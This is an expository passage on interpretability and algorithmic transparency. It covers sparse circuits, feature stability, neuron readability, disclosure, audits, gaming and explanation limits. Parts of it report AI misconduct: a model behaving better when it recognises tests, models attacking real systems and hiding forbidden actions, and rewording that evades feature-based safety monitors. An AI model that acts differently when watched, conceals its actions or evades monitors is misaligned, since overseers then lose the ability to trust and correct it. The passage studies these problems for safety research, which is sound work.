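Researchers can train a network that is easier to take apart instead of studying an imitation of one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and other OpenAI researchers forced most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part the model did not need for a given task and studied what was left.

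One task was to complete Python code by closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detected quotation marks of either kind and another distinguished single from double. An attention step used the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determined which mark the network produced. A person can follow this circuit from input to output, so for this task it is simulatable as well as decomposable.

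For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger networks balanced the two better, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and widely used language models have thousands of times as many. The method is closer to Rudin's approach than to the study of finished networks, since developers have to accept the restriction before training begins. The researchers had only preliminary results on using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones.

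### How features change when the wording does

The internal features that a safety team uses to monitor a model should stay much the same when someone rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which the main features of a sentence indicate that someone is cultivating a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the main features are about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

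They tested this on five small language models, using autoencoders, transcoders or both. They took the 20 strongest features before and after each change and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 that share 15 features contain 25 different features in total, so their index is 15/25 = 0.6. The table gives the average over each model's layers.

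| Model and replacement | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
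| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.13 means that about five of the 20 features remained after the rewording, and 0.54 means that about 14 did. Rewordings that Ladner and Althoff did not try might leave fewer. The transcoder was much more stable than the autoencoder on GPT-2 but much less stable on Gemma 2.

Some of the changes come from the original model rather than the replacement networks, because the model may itself process a reworded sentence differently. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21 percent of the time. To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff measured how much a replacement could differ from the original. For each word, they defined a region containing the numerical representations of all its synonyms. They used verification software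 to prove an upper limit on the error anywhere in the resulting set of activations. For GPT-2, the errors grew in later layers until, in their view, the features arguably meant little.

Training one GPT-2 autoencoder to account for this limit lowered the limit by about 90 percent and cut the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9. Yet the software could prove survival under every substitution for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Ladner and Althoff reasonably attribute this to GPT-2, since the autoencoder now matched it much more closely. It could also be partly because very similar activations have different descriptions, as (0.6, 0.8) did in the lender's layer.

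The largest model in the study had about two billion parameters, and the proofs covered one layer at a time because the software cannot yet handle a whole model. A more capable model might respond more consistently to paraphrases, in which case its features might be more stable too. Until someone tests this, an auditor has little reason to treat a missing feature as evidence that a request is harmless.

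### Whether the neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether researchers need replacement networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons.

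He also returned to InceptionV1, where he and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He blames weak tools and faults in the architecture that made later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using other researchers' improvements for helping deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, a smaller network should pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata found that it used broader concepts instead, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

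He thinks an apparently arbitrary mixture is usually a concept that has spread to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. According to an MIT Technology Review report that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, the neuron that responded to cats and cars has a similar explanation, because it detected a V shape common to both.

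Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results are hard to compare because the models, tools and definition of "one function" all differ. Cammarata calls his figures preliminary and warns that they depend on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it.

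*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a second study by Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model that uses only some of its parts for each token raised its loss by just 2.9 percent. Most neurons needed only one explanation, and explanations written by software helped predict when neurons would activate. Goodfire offers these results as evidence that people can interpret neurons directly. The blogger testingthewaters found the work well thought out but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures.

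Other researchers were less impressed with the original essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.

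Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent need not contradict each other, because knowing when a neuron becomes active is different from knowing how the network computes that activity and what effect it has later. A researcher could correctly label all 100 hidden units in the lender's network and still not know why it refused an applicant, because the refusal depends on how the units' outputs combine. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter. If his estimates hold up, researchers will have a much better starting point than they expected, but they will still have most of the explaining to do.

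### Putting activations into words

Some recent methods translate a model's internal state into language without first listing its features. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text and uses the result to translate a layer's activations into words, but some positions add a lot of noise to the average. An improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group and in practice discards the groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did, though they present the work as preliminary.

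Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary language. In Activation Oracles, a December 2025 project listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, models learned to answer questions about their own activations. A safety team could ask such a model whether it had recognised a test, and would not need to know in advance which feature to look for.

The answers are easier to understand than a list of features but harder to trust. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online critique, argues that a related method can invent thoughts the model never had, and that researchers cannot trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it. The answers are text explanations in Lipton's sense, and like the sentences from Krening's system, they can be plausible without being faithful, even though the software has access to the model's internal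 state. Researchers can check an answer by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the answer implies.

### Full understanding or partial understanding that is useful now

Researchers who study the inside of networks disagree about how much they should try to understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao defended the most ambitious aim, which is to understand fully how networks work. Two explanations of a model can predict the same behaviour, for instance that it is honest and that it behaves well only while people are watching. Knowing the mechanism could show which is true. Gao compared this to giving a programmer a proper debugger instead of making her print out values and guess. He regarded the small circuits in sparse networks as progress towards full understanding.

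Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely given up on taking trained networks apart to understand them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that they would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure progress by objective tasks. The change followed a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be, and the autoencoders often did poorly on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. *Methodological disaster zone*, on Potts's Stanford website, likewise notes that autoencoders did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering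 their behaviour.

Their main example of useful work came from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it had got better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones. The team did not rule out ambitious work succeeding with more time. But according to Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda has said that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

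On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that developers are becoming less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model had represented internally when it acted.

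Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists predict the weather without following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott thought researchers should likewise study networks by starting from large-scale patterns. Their argument is strong against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against looking for circuits behind particular behaviours, since some of these, like the one for quotation marks, have proved to be small.

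The practical approach also has critics. One reader of the DeepMind post replied that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, so choosing research by its expected use may rule out the most important discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simple methods on a measurable task, work survives by meeting that standard, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

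The right approach depends partly on what researchers want to prove. They can show that a model recognises tests by finding just one relevant direction and demonstrating its effect, but to show that it has no hidden tendency to deceive, they would have to account for every part that could produce one. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. They also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to address the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

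### What full success would deliver

If the ambitious programme fully succeeded, researchers could state the function of each part of a large network and of each connection between parts, and the network would be decomposable in Lipton's sense. Some parts would have meanings that are awkward to put into words, such as the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself", but a person could grasp these meanings one at a time.

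A large network would not be simulatable even if all its parts were labelled, because it is too big for a person to work through. Reading Qwen3-32B's parameters at one per second would take about a thousand years. A person might be able to follow a small circuit behind one output, much as a loan officer can trace one applicant through a decision tree with a million leaves, but would need software to search the labelled parts of the whole network. Even single circuits may be hard to find, since theorists have proved that some versions of the search are computationally intractable and that more than one circuit can fit the same behaviour.

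A complete account of one finished network would not make the training algorithm more transparent. It would not prove that training will settle on a unique answer, and the developer would have to examine the next version again. Labels are also based on inputs that someone has tried. A neuron that responds only to boats in every test might respond to something else in a situation nobody has thought of, unless researchers have worked out its function from the weights that feed into it. testingthewaters recalls that one of the original reasons for studying mechanisms was to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and labels based only on examples would not fully serve that purpose.

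A refused loan applicant could not use a map of millions of features herself, but an auditor could search it for a feature that represented her race or neighbourhood, alter that feature and see whether her score changed. This could reveal a form of discrimination that nobody had thought to test for. The auditor would need the lender's permission to examine the weights and activations.

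## The view that disclosure and testing should come before understanding

An auditor does not need to look inside the lender's network to ask how often it refuses people who would have repaid, whether it makes this mistake more often with women than with men, and whose records the lender used to train it. Supporters of disclosure and testing think accountability depends mainly on facts like these. They want organisations to report a system's purpose, data, design choices and error rates, and they do not think people need to understand its calculations first.

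Weller gives the example of self-driving cars. People who ask for these cars to be transparent mostly want them to be safe, and engineers might save more lives by working on safety directly. Weller thinks it could make sense to allow a car on the roads without full transparency if it passed safety tests like those aircraft autopilots already have to pass and hardly ever crashed in practice.

### What published code leaves out

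Publishing source code is the most obvious kind of disclosure. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that it is often neither sufficient nor necessary for showing that a system is fair.

Few people can read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may not contain the decision rule. Reading the lender's training program would reveal that it minimises squared error, but not the numbers 40, 0.5, −0.6 and −8, which come from past borrowers' records. Bulgaria passed a law requiring much of its government's software to be open source, but Weller points out that people may learn little from the algorithms without the data. Publishing a large network's weights as well would not explain its outputs. *Seeing Without Knowing*, a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, takes its title from this problem.

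Organisations can also keep simple systems secret. New York City assigns pupils to schools by combining priority rules with random numbers. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the city does not disclose the process to parents, and officials cite trade secrecy and the worry that parents would game it. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. That is hard to accept for the largest networks, but an organisation that uses an uninterpretable system has usually chosen it over an interpretable one.

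Efforts to make government AI more transparent have moved away from source code and data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. One reason is that the existing approach to open government had done little to spread information or improve how agencies used algorithms.

### Proving that an organisation followed its own rule

People can read and understand a published rule and still not know whether the organisation used it. Suppose an official allocates 10 visas among 1,000 applicants by lottery, using a program that gives each applicant a random number and picks the 10 lowest. The official can publish the program and then run it repeatedly until a friend wins. The friend has a one in a hundred chance in each run, so 300 runs give a 95 percent chance of at least one win. Nobody could detect the fraud from the code or the result, because the program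 can produce that result.

Kroll and colleagues proposed a change to the program for the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery. The program would calculate all its random numbers from one starting value, called a seed, so that anyone who knows the seed could repeat the draw. To keep the official running the lottery from choosing a seed that gives the result he wants, they would combine a value he fixed in advance with values from the applicants and a trusted outside source.

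Other techniques let an organisation prove things about a rule while keeping it secret. A cryptographic commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the organisation cannot later substitute a different file. The lender could publish a commitment to its scorecard before accepting any applications. For each applicant, it would then publish a commitment to the facts it used about her and another to its decision.

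A zero-knowledge proof would let anyone check that the committed scorecard, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision, without revealing any of the three. The lender could also prove that changing the applicant's sex would not affect her score. If she challenged the decision in court, a judge could order the lender to open the commitments. These methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

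An unfair rule can have this property too. The lender might prove that it never uses an applicant's sex, even if it relies on a feature that closely tracks sex. The proof would also be valid if the lender had recorded the applicant's income wrongly.

### Testing results instead of explaining them

Tests can reveal unfair treatment even when nobody knows its cause. Kroll and colleagues cite Ian Ayres's study of car dealers, in which salespeople offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men, although everyone used the same bargaining strategy. Ayres could show this without knowing how the salespeople decided on a price.

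Doctors use treatments they cannot explain, such as lithium for stabilising mood, while some treatments based on convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In a trial with people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than those who did not take them.

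If medical theories fail this often, a good explanation of a model's advice is weaker evidence than a trial of that advice. On this view, regulators should approve a model only for tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with current care in trials on new patients, and repeat the tests as conditions change.

Supporters of testing also argue that the prediction in the asthma case was accurate under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. They are right, but tests on past records would not have exposed the danger, because the asthmatics in those records had already received intensive treatment. A trial might have exposed it, but only after some asthmatics had gone home untreated. People who read the rule noticed the problem before anyone was hurt.

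Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against letting black boxes make medical decisions on their own, but not against all medical AI systems that lack an explanation.

Kroll and colleagues have doubts about publishing code, but they consider tests from outside the least powerful way to check software. They describe an experiment in which changing a user's gender changed which online job advertisements appeared. The researchers could not tell what caused the difference or whether it would appear elsewhere, so it would be hard to correct. Companies can also design products to pass tests, as Volkswagen did with engine software that defeated an emissions test. A language model may behave better when it recognises a test, which Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

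Testing also has a mathematical limit. Computer scientists have proved that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. People can still prove a great deal about programs written with proof in mind. Kroll and colleagues therefore want developers to plan for oversight from the start, because adding it to a finished system is much harder.

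### Error rates as a reason to demand more

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg propose a way to decide how much an organisation should disclose. They treat organisations that make important decisions as agents of the public, which has an interest in good decisions but cannot see how much effort went into them. For example, a lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, most of the harm falls on the applicant. The lender therefore has less reason to prevent that second mistake.

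An error profile shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake and for whom. For example, the lender might make 100 mistakes among 1,000 men and 100 among 1,000 women, an error rate of 10 percent for both groups. If it wrongly approves 70 men and wrongly refuses 30, but wrongly approves 30 women and wrongly refuses 70, its mistakes mostly help men and hurt women. The COMPAS scores used in American courts had a similar pattern. Overall error rates were about the same for Black and white defendants, but COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white defendants.

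An overall error rate can also hide a large gap between groups. A rate of 10 percent could mean 3 percent for one group and 35 percent for another, if the second group made up about a fifth of applicants.

Cofone and Strandburg would require organisations to publish an error profile and the share of each group that received a favourable decision. They see no legitimate objection on grounds of gaming or trade secrecy, because these figures do not reveal how the system works. If the figures look suspicious, the organisation would have to justify them or, failing that, disclose more.

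Making more errors of one kind than another is sometimes justified. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, is harder to defend because between 99.4 and 99.9 percent of its predictions, depending on the crime, were false alarms. Cofone and Strandburg attribute this to incentives, since a police department will complain when the program misses a crime but has little reason to complain about a false alarm.

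Calculating an error profile can be difficult. The lender can see which approved applicants failed to repay, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants who score below 50 and see how many repay. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. They regard an organisation's failure to produce any error profile as a warning sign.

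A more serious problem is that the records may be biased. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests equally well for every group and still overestimate how often that group offends. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge this problem with COMPAS. The problem weakens their claim that a system with equal error profiles can reasonably be considered unbiased, unless someone has also checked the records.

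None of these disclosures requires a readable model. Cofone and Strandburg claim that organisations can reveal a lot about even the most opaque systems, and they cite as support the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose.

### How an explanation can reveal a secret model

Some explanations reveal more about a model than the lender may want. Suppose it keeps its formula secret but tells each applicant her score and how much the score would change if each feature rose by one unit. The refused applicant receives the numbers 33, 0.5, −0.6 and −8. She now has all three weights, and because she knows her own income, debt ratio and late payments, she can calculate the constant:

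33 − (0.5 × 60) + (0.6 × 35) + (8 × 2) = 40.

One letter has given her the whole scorecard. If the lender sent out only scores, a competitor would need four of them, because the formula has four unknown numbers. It could compare the applicant with three people who each differ from her by one unit in one feature:

| Income (thousands) | Debt ratio | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 2 | 33 |
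| 61 | 35 | 2 | 33.5 |
| 60 | 36 | 2 | 32.4 |
| 60 | 35 | 3 | 25 |

Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives the weights. A different set of four people would also work, provided their facts differ enough for the four equations to have a single solution.

A more complicated model is harder to copy. If the lender adds the "strain" term, which penalises debt above half of income, the applicant's letter lists a score of 31 and effects of 0.7, −1 and −8. These numbers describe the formula only for people with some strain, so a competitor would also need a letter to someone without any, which would list effects of 0.5, −0.6 and −8. A network with 100 hidden units can divide applicants into a great many such groups, each with its own list of effects.

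Cofone and Strandburg argue that competitors can rarely reconstruct a decision system, because its results are spread among many people and often only the organisation using it can evaluate them. Their argument is stronger for a neural network than for a scorecard, which four applicants could reconstruct by comparing their scores.

### How disclosure can expose private information

Explanations and disclosures can reveal facts about people other than the one who asked. If the lender explains a refusal by citing the five past borrowers most similar to the applicant, it has to show her some of their financial details. If she knows one of them, removing the names may not hide that person's identity. Even a group's error rates can reveal a person's record if the group is small enough.

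A model's weights can also contain information about individuals. When a linear model with a constant is fitted to minimize squared error, its predictions for the training records add up to the same total as the true labels. If the lender trained its scorecard in this way on 100 borrowers, someone who knows the three features of all 100 and the repayment marks of 99 can use the exact weights to calculate every borrower's score and find the missing mark. If the scores add up to 6,200 and the 99 known marks to 6,130, the missing mark is 70.

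Few attackers would know that much, and rounding the weights would make the answer less precise. But this shows that publishing a model can expose its training data even if the lender never releases any records.

Weller notes that one person can want both privacy and transparency. A borrower may want her lender to protect her own records and also to explain a system that learned from other people's. The result of a decision can be private too. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits, where publishing each decision would reveal who was under investigation and perhaps something about their finances.

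### When people game a published rule

Organisations often say that people would exploit a published rule. Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, people can change that stand-in, the change is easy enough to be worthwhile, and it improves their result without making them more deserving.

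Of the scorecard's three features, only the debt ratio clearly meets all four conditions. Applicants cannot undo late payments. If the lender verifies income, applicants have to actually increase it, which is difficult and does help them repay. But borrowers can lower their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, as in Lipton's example. If the refused applicant had only one late payment, she would score 41, and doubling her limit would raise her score to 51.5. The lender would then approve her loan even though she was no better able to repay it.

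The lender could keep the weight on the debt ratio secret, or instead measure debt against income, which a higher credit limit does not affect. Cofone and Strandburg generally prefer better measures, because accurate ones tend to be hard to game. They describe a charity that wants to hire people committed to community service. Many applicants would volunteer for ten hours to get the job, but hardly anyone without that commitment would volunteer ten hours a week for five years. An exception is a measure that is accurate only by coincidence. Police might be able to identify a gang's members by watching who enters its hideout, but the gang could move once it found out.

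Secrecy can also make decisions worse. Someone who earns $90,000, has a debt ratio of 30 percent and has never paid late scores 67. If, without knowing the scoring rule, she closes half of her credit lines to look responsible, her debt ratio doubles and her score falls to 49. The lender then refuses a creditworthy borrower. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2021 paper by Ghalme and colleagues that compared secret rules with published ones designed to withstand strategic behaviour, and found that publishing the rules can make predictions more accurate.

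FICO keeps its exact credit-scoring formula secret to make it harder to game. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that a firm can benefit from disclosing its algorithm even when gaming makes one of its measures useless. In the model, a firm trying to hire talented applicants uses one feature that makes people more productive, such as training, and another that is merely correlated with talent and very easy to fake.

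A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Getting the job is worth 8 to every applicant, and each month of training reduces that value by 2 for talented people and by 4 for everyone else. At first the firm secretly looks for a hobby that talented people happen to share, so they get the job without training. When the firm publishes its rule, everyone claims to have the hobby, and it no longer identifies talent. Talented applicants must now train for slightly more than two months, because two months of training cancels out the full value of the job for everyone else. The firm hires the same people as before, but they are now trained and gain slightly less than 4 from the job instead of 8.

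If training costs everyone about the same, both groups may train and get jobs. The firm can then no longer tell them apart, but it still benefits if training makes people productive enough. Applicants may also benefit if the training is not too expensive. In most cases, though, Wang and colleagues found that applicants prefer secrecy when the firm prefers openness, and vice versa.

The firm gains from publishing its rule only if it has a useful feature that people can improve. If a lender's only information besides the debt ratio were past late payments, which nobody can change, publishing the rule would just make the debt ratio less informative.

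### When accurate information makes everyone worse off

Disclosure can do harm even if nobody cheats and no secret formula or private record gets out. Weller borrows an example from the mathematician Frank Kelly in which six cars travel from S to T. Three go through U and three through V. The delay on each road, in minutes, depends on the number of cars using it, x:

- S to U, and V to T: 10x
- S to V, and U to T: x + 50

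Every driver spends 30 minutes on one road and 53 on the other, for a total of 83. Then the drivers learn of a road from U to V with a delay of x + 10. One driver who had been going through U tries the route S–U–V–T. She spends 30 minutes reaching U, 11 on the new road and 40 on the road from V to T, which now has four cars. Her trip takes 81 minutes, two fewer than before. The drivers who go from S to V now take 93. One of them switches to the new route and takes 92.

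At that point all three routes take 92 minutes, and any driver who changed route would take longer. Learning about an existing road has added nine minutes to everyone's trip. This happened because each driver made a sensible choice but ignored the delay it causes for others, not because anyone lied or exploited a faulty measure.

In another version, the drivers know about the road, but there is an even chance that roadworks add 30 minutes to it. If they cannot find out whether there are roadworks, the average delay of 15 minutes keeps everyone off the road, and the journey takes 83 minutes. If they can find out, they avoid the road when there are roadworks and take 83 minutes, and use it when there are none and take 92, so their average journey rises to 87.5 minutes.

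The example shows that accurate public information can be harmful, but not that it often is. Secrecy is also not the only remedy, since a toll that drivers minded more than losing two minutes would have kept the first driver on her old route.

### Who benefits from secrecy, and who could see the details

The organisations that warn about these drawbacks often benefit from secrecy, because it can hide bias or poor work. Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to examine such warnings instead of simply accepting them. A lender that approves many people who default has not tried very hard to prevent undeserved approvals, so its worry that openness would produce more of them deserves some suspicion.

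Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by letting developers recover their investment. This justification is weak when a government has already paid a company to build the system, and weaker still when the system makes so many mistakes that there is little worth copying. The case for some secrecy is much stronger when a system is accurate, expensive to develop and on sale to competing firms.

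Organisations also do not have to disclose the same information to everyone. They can start with facts that carry little risk and release more if those facts suggest a problem. They can show sensitive details to independent auditors, a government agency or, in a lawsuit, the other side's experts.

| Who receives it | What the lender could disclose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, sources of data, approval and error rates for each group | Exposing people in very small groups |
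| A refused applicant | The facts it used about her and the reasons for the decision | Gaming, and gradual exposure of the formula |
| An auditor bound to secrecy | Formula, code, training records and test results | An auditor who is careless or too close to the lender |

Auditors need oversight too. An auditor who depends on the lender for income may be reluctant to criticise it, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds the work. Auditors may also need to understand both lending and machine learning, a rare combination. Even a good audit can show only that the scorecard works well in general. If the lender recorded the refused applicant's income incorrectly, she may be the only person who would notice, and only if the lender tells her what figure it used.

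## Whether an explanation can be short, faithful and stable at once

An applicant who is refused a loan would like an explanation that is short enough to read in a few minutes, faithful to what the lender's model computes, and stable, meaning that it would have been the same if the lender had retrained the model the next day. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, no explanation can have all three properties. These proofs cover every method anyone might invent, but only where their assumptions hold and only for their definitions of words like "faithful".

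### Brevity against complete faithfulness

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation of the model, and that explanation is completely faithful.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The digits "01" repeated a million times have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while two million random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them must essentially contain them all. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y when given the question x.

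Performance is measured by perplexity, which is 1/Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and taking the logarithm to base 2 turns this into 3 bits. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every answer the model might give to x. With binary code, the theorem is

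−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

|e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the most bits that one character can take up, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model or the question. Apart from the small terms, the log perplexity and the length of the explanation must together be at least as large as the complexity of the answer. The same holds on average over many questions.

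The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that reproduces the answer. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer, then divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per answer, each as long as that answer's probability. Any answer can then be identified by a number inside its interval. An answer with a probability of 1/8 needs about three binary digits, plus a few more to distinguish it from its neighbours. The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program together reproduce the answer, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

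An explanation has to be long only where a model has stored something that can't be stated briefly. If a chatbot has memorised a table of 1,000 random digits and prints it on request, the table's complexity is about 3,322 bits. The model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so the first term is almost zero, and a completely faithful explanation needs about 3,300 bits, in effect enough to contain the table. If the chatbot instead picked 1,000 digits at random, any particular result would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the first term would be about 3,322 bits. The theorem would then set no minimum length for the explanation, and "it picks each digit at random" would be complete.

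Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, which has no agreed mathematical definition. Their proof assumes only that people cannot interpret a very long explanation. Someone reading English nonstop at an average speed would get through about 4 billion bits in a year, so a model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take four years to read. A model's weights are therefore a completely faithful explanation, but they are too long for anyone to use. The theorem also rules out long explanations that might be easy to follow because they are regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, since these could be written in a short form.

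The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much more than the length of the answer, and the inequality never requires an explanation of one answer to be much longer than that. For the refused applicant, whose answer is a single number, "your score is 33" is completely faithful by this definition because it lets anyone calculate the model's output for her, but it does not tell her why she got that score. Suzuki and Wang note that one can count the model's internal states as part of its output, which would force the explanation to cover the calculation too.

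They also concede that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is. They suspect that no short program could generate good text, because good text generation came only with large language models, but they call this a hypothesis. The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations. It sets no minimum length for an explanation that is wrong in one case out of a thousand, or that covers only part of the model's behaviour.

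### How much a simpler explanation must leave out

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, starts from the model's complexity instead of its environment's. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, the kind Rudin objects to, and proves that it must differ from the model on some input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same Kolmogorov complexity, so the explanation would not be simpler.

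The complexity in this theorem is the length of the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be far less than the model's size. A network with 501 parameters could compute exactly the lender's scorecard, with most of its weights at zero or cancelling out. The scorecard would then be a short and perfect explanation of the network. A network's size alone therefore doesn't show that a faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang's result does give a reason to expect real complexity, because a model that performs well on a complex task must have absorbed some of that task's complexity.

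The guaranteed disagreement might also affect only one applicant in a million. Rao therefore asks how complex an explanation must be to keep its error below a chosen level. For functions whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, the necessary complexity can grow exponentially with the number of input features, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, with ten levels per feature, a table of scores has 1,000 entries for three features and 10³⁰ for 30. The exponential growth applies to the hardest of these functions, but a linear scorecard with 30 features needs only 31 numbers.

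An explanation of part of a model can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole. A network with three features and 100 hidden units of the kind described earlier can divide applicants into as many as 166,751 regions, but within each region its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Four numbers, the three weights and the constant, therefore describe the score exactly for the refused applicant and everyone else in her region. They would be wrong for people outside it, so the lender would also need to tell her where the region ends.

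Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error at once. That follows if the error is measured over a whole complex model, but not if a rule asks for an accurate account of one decision.

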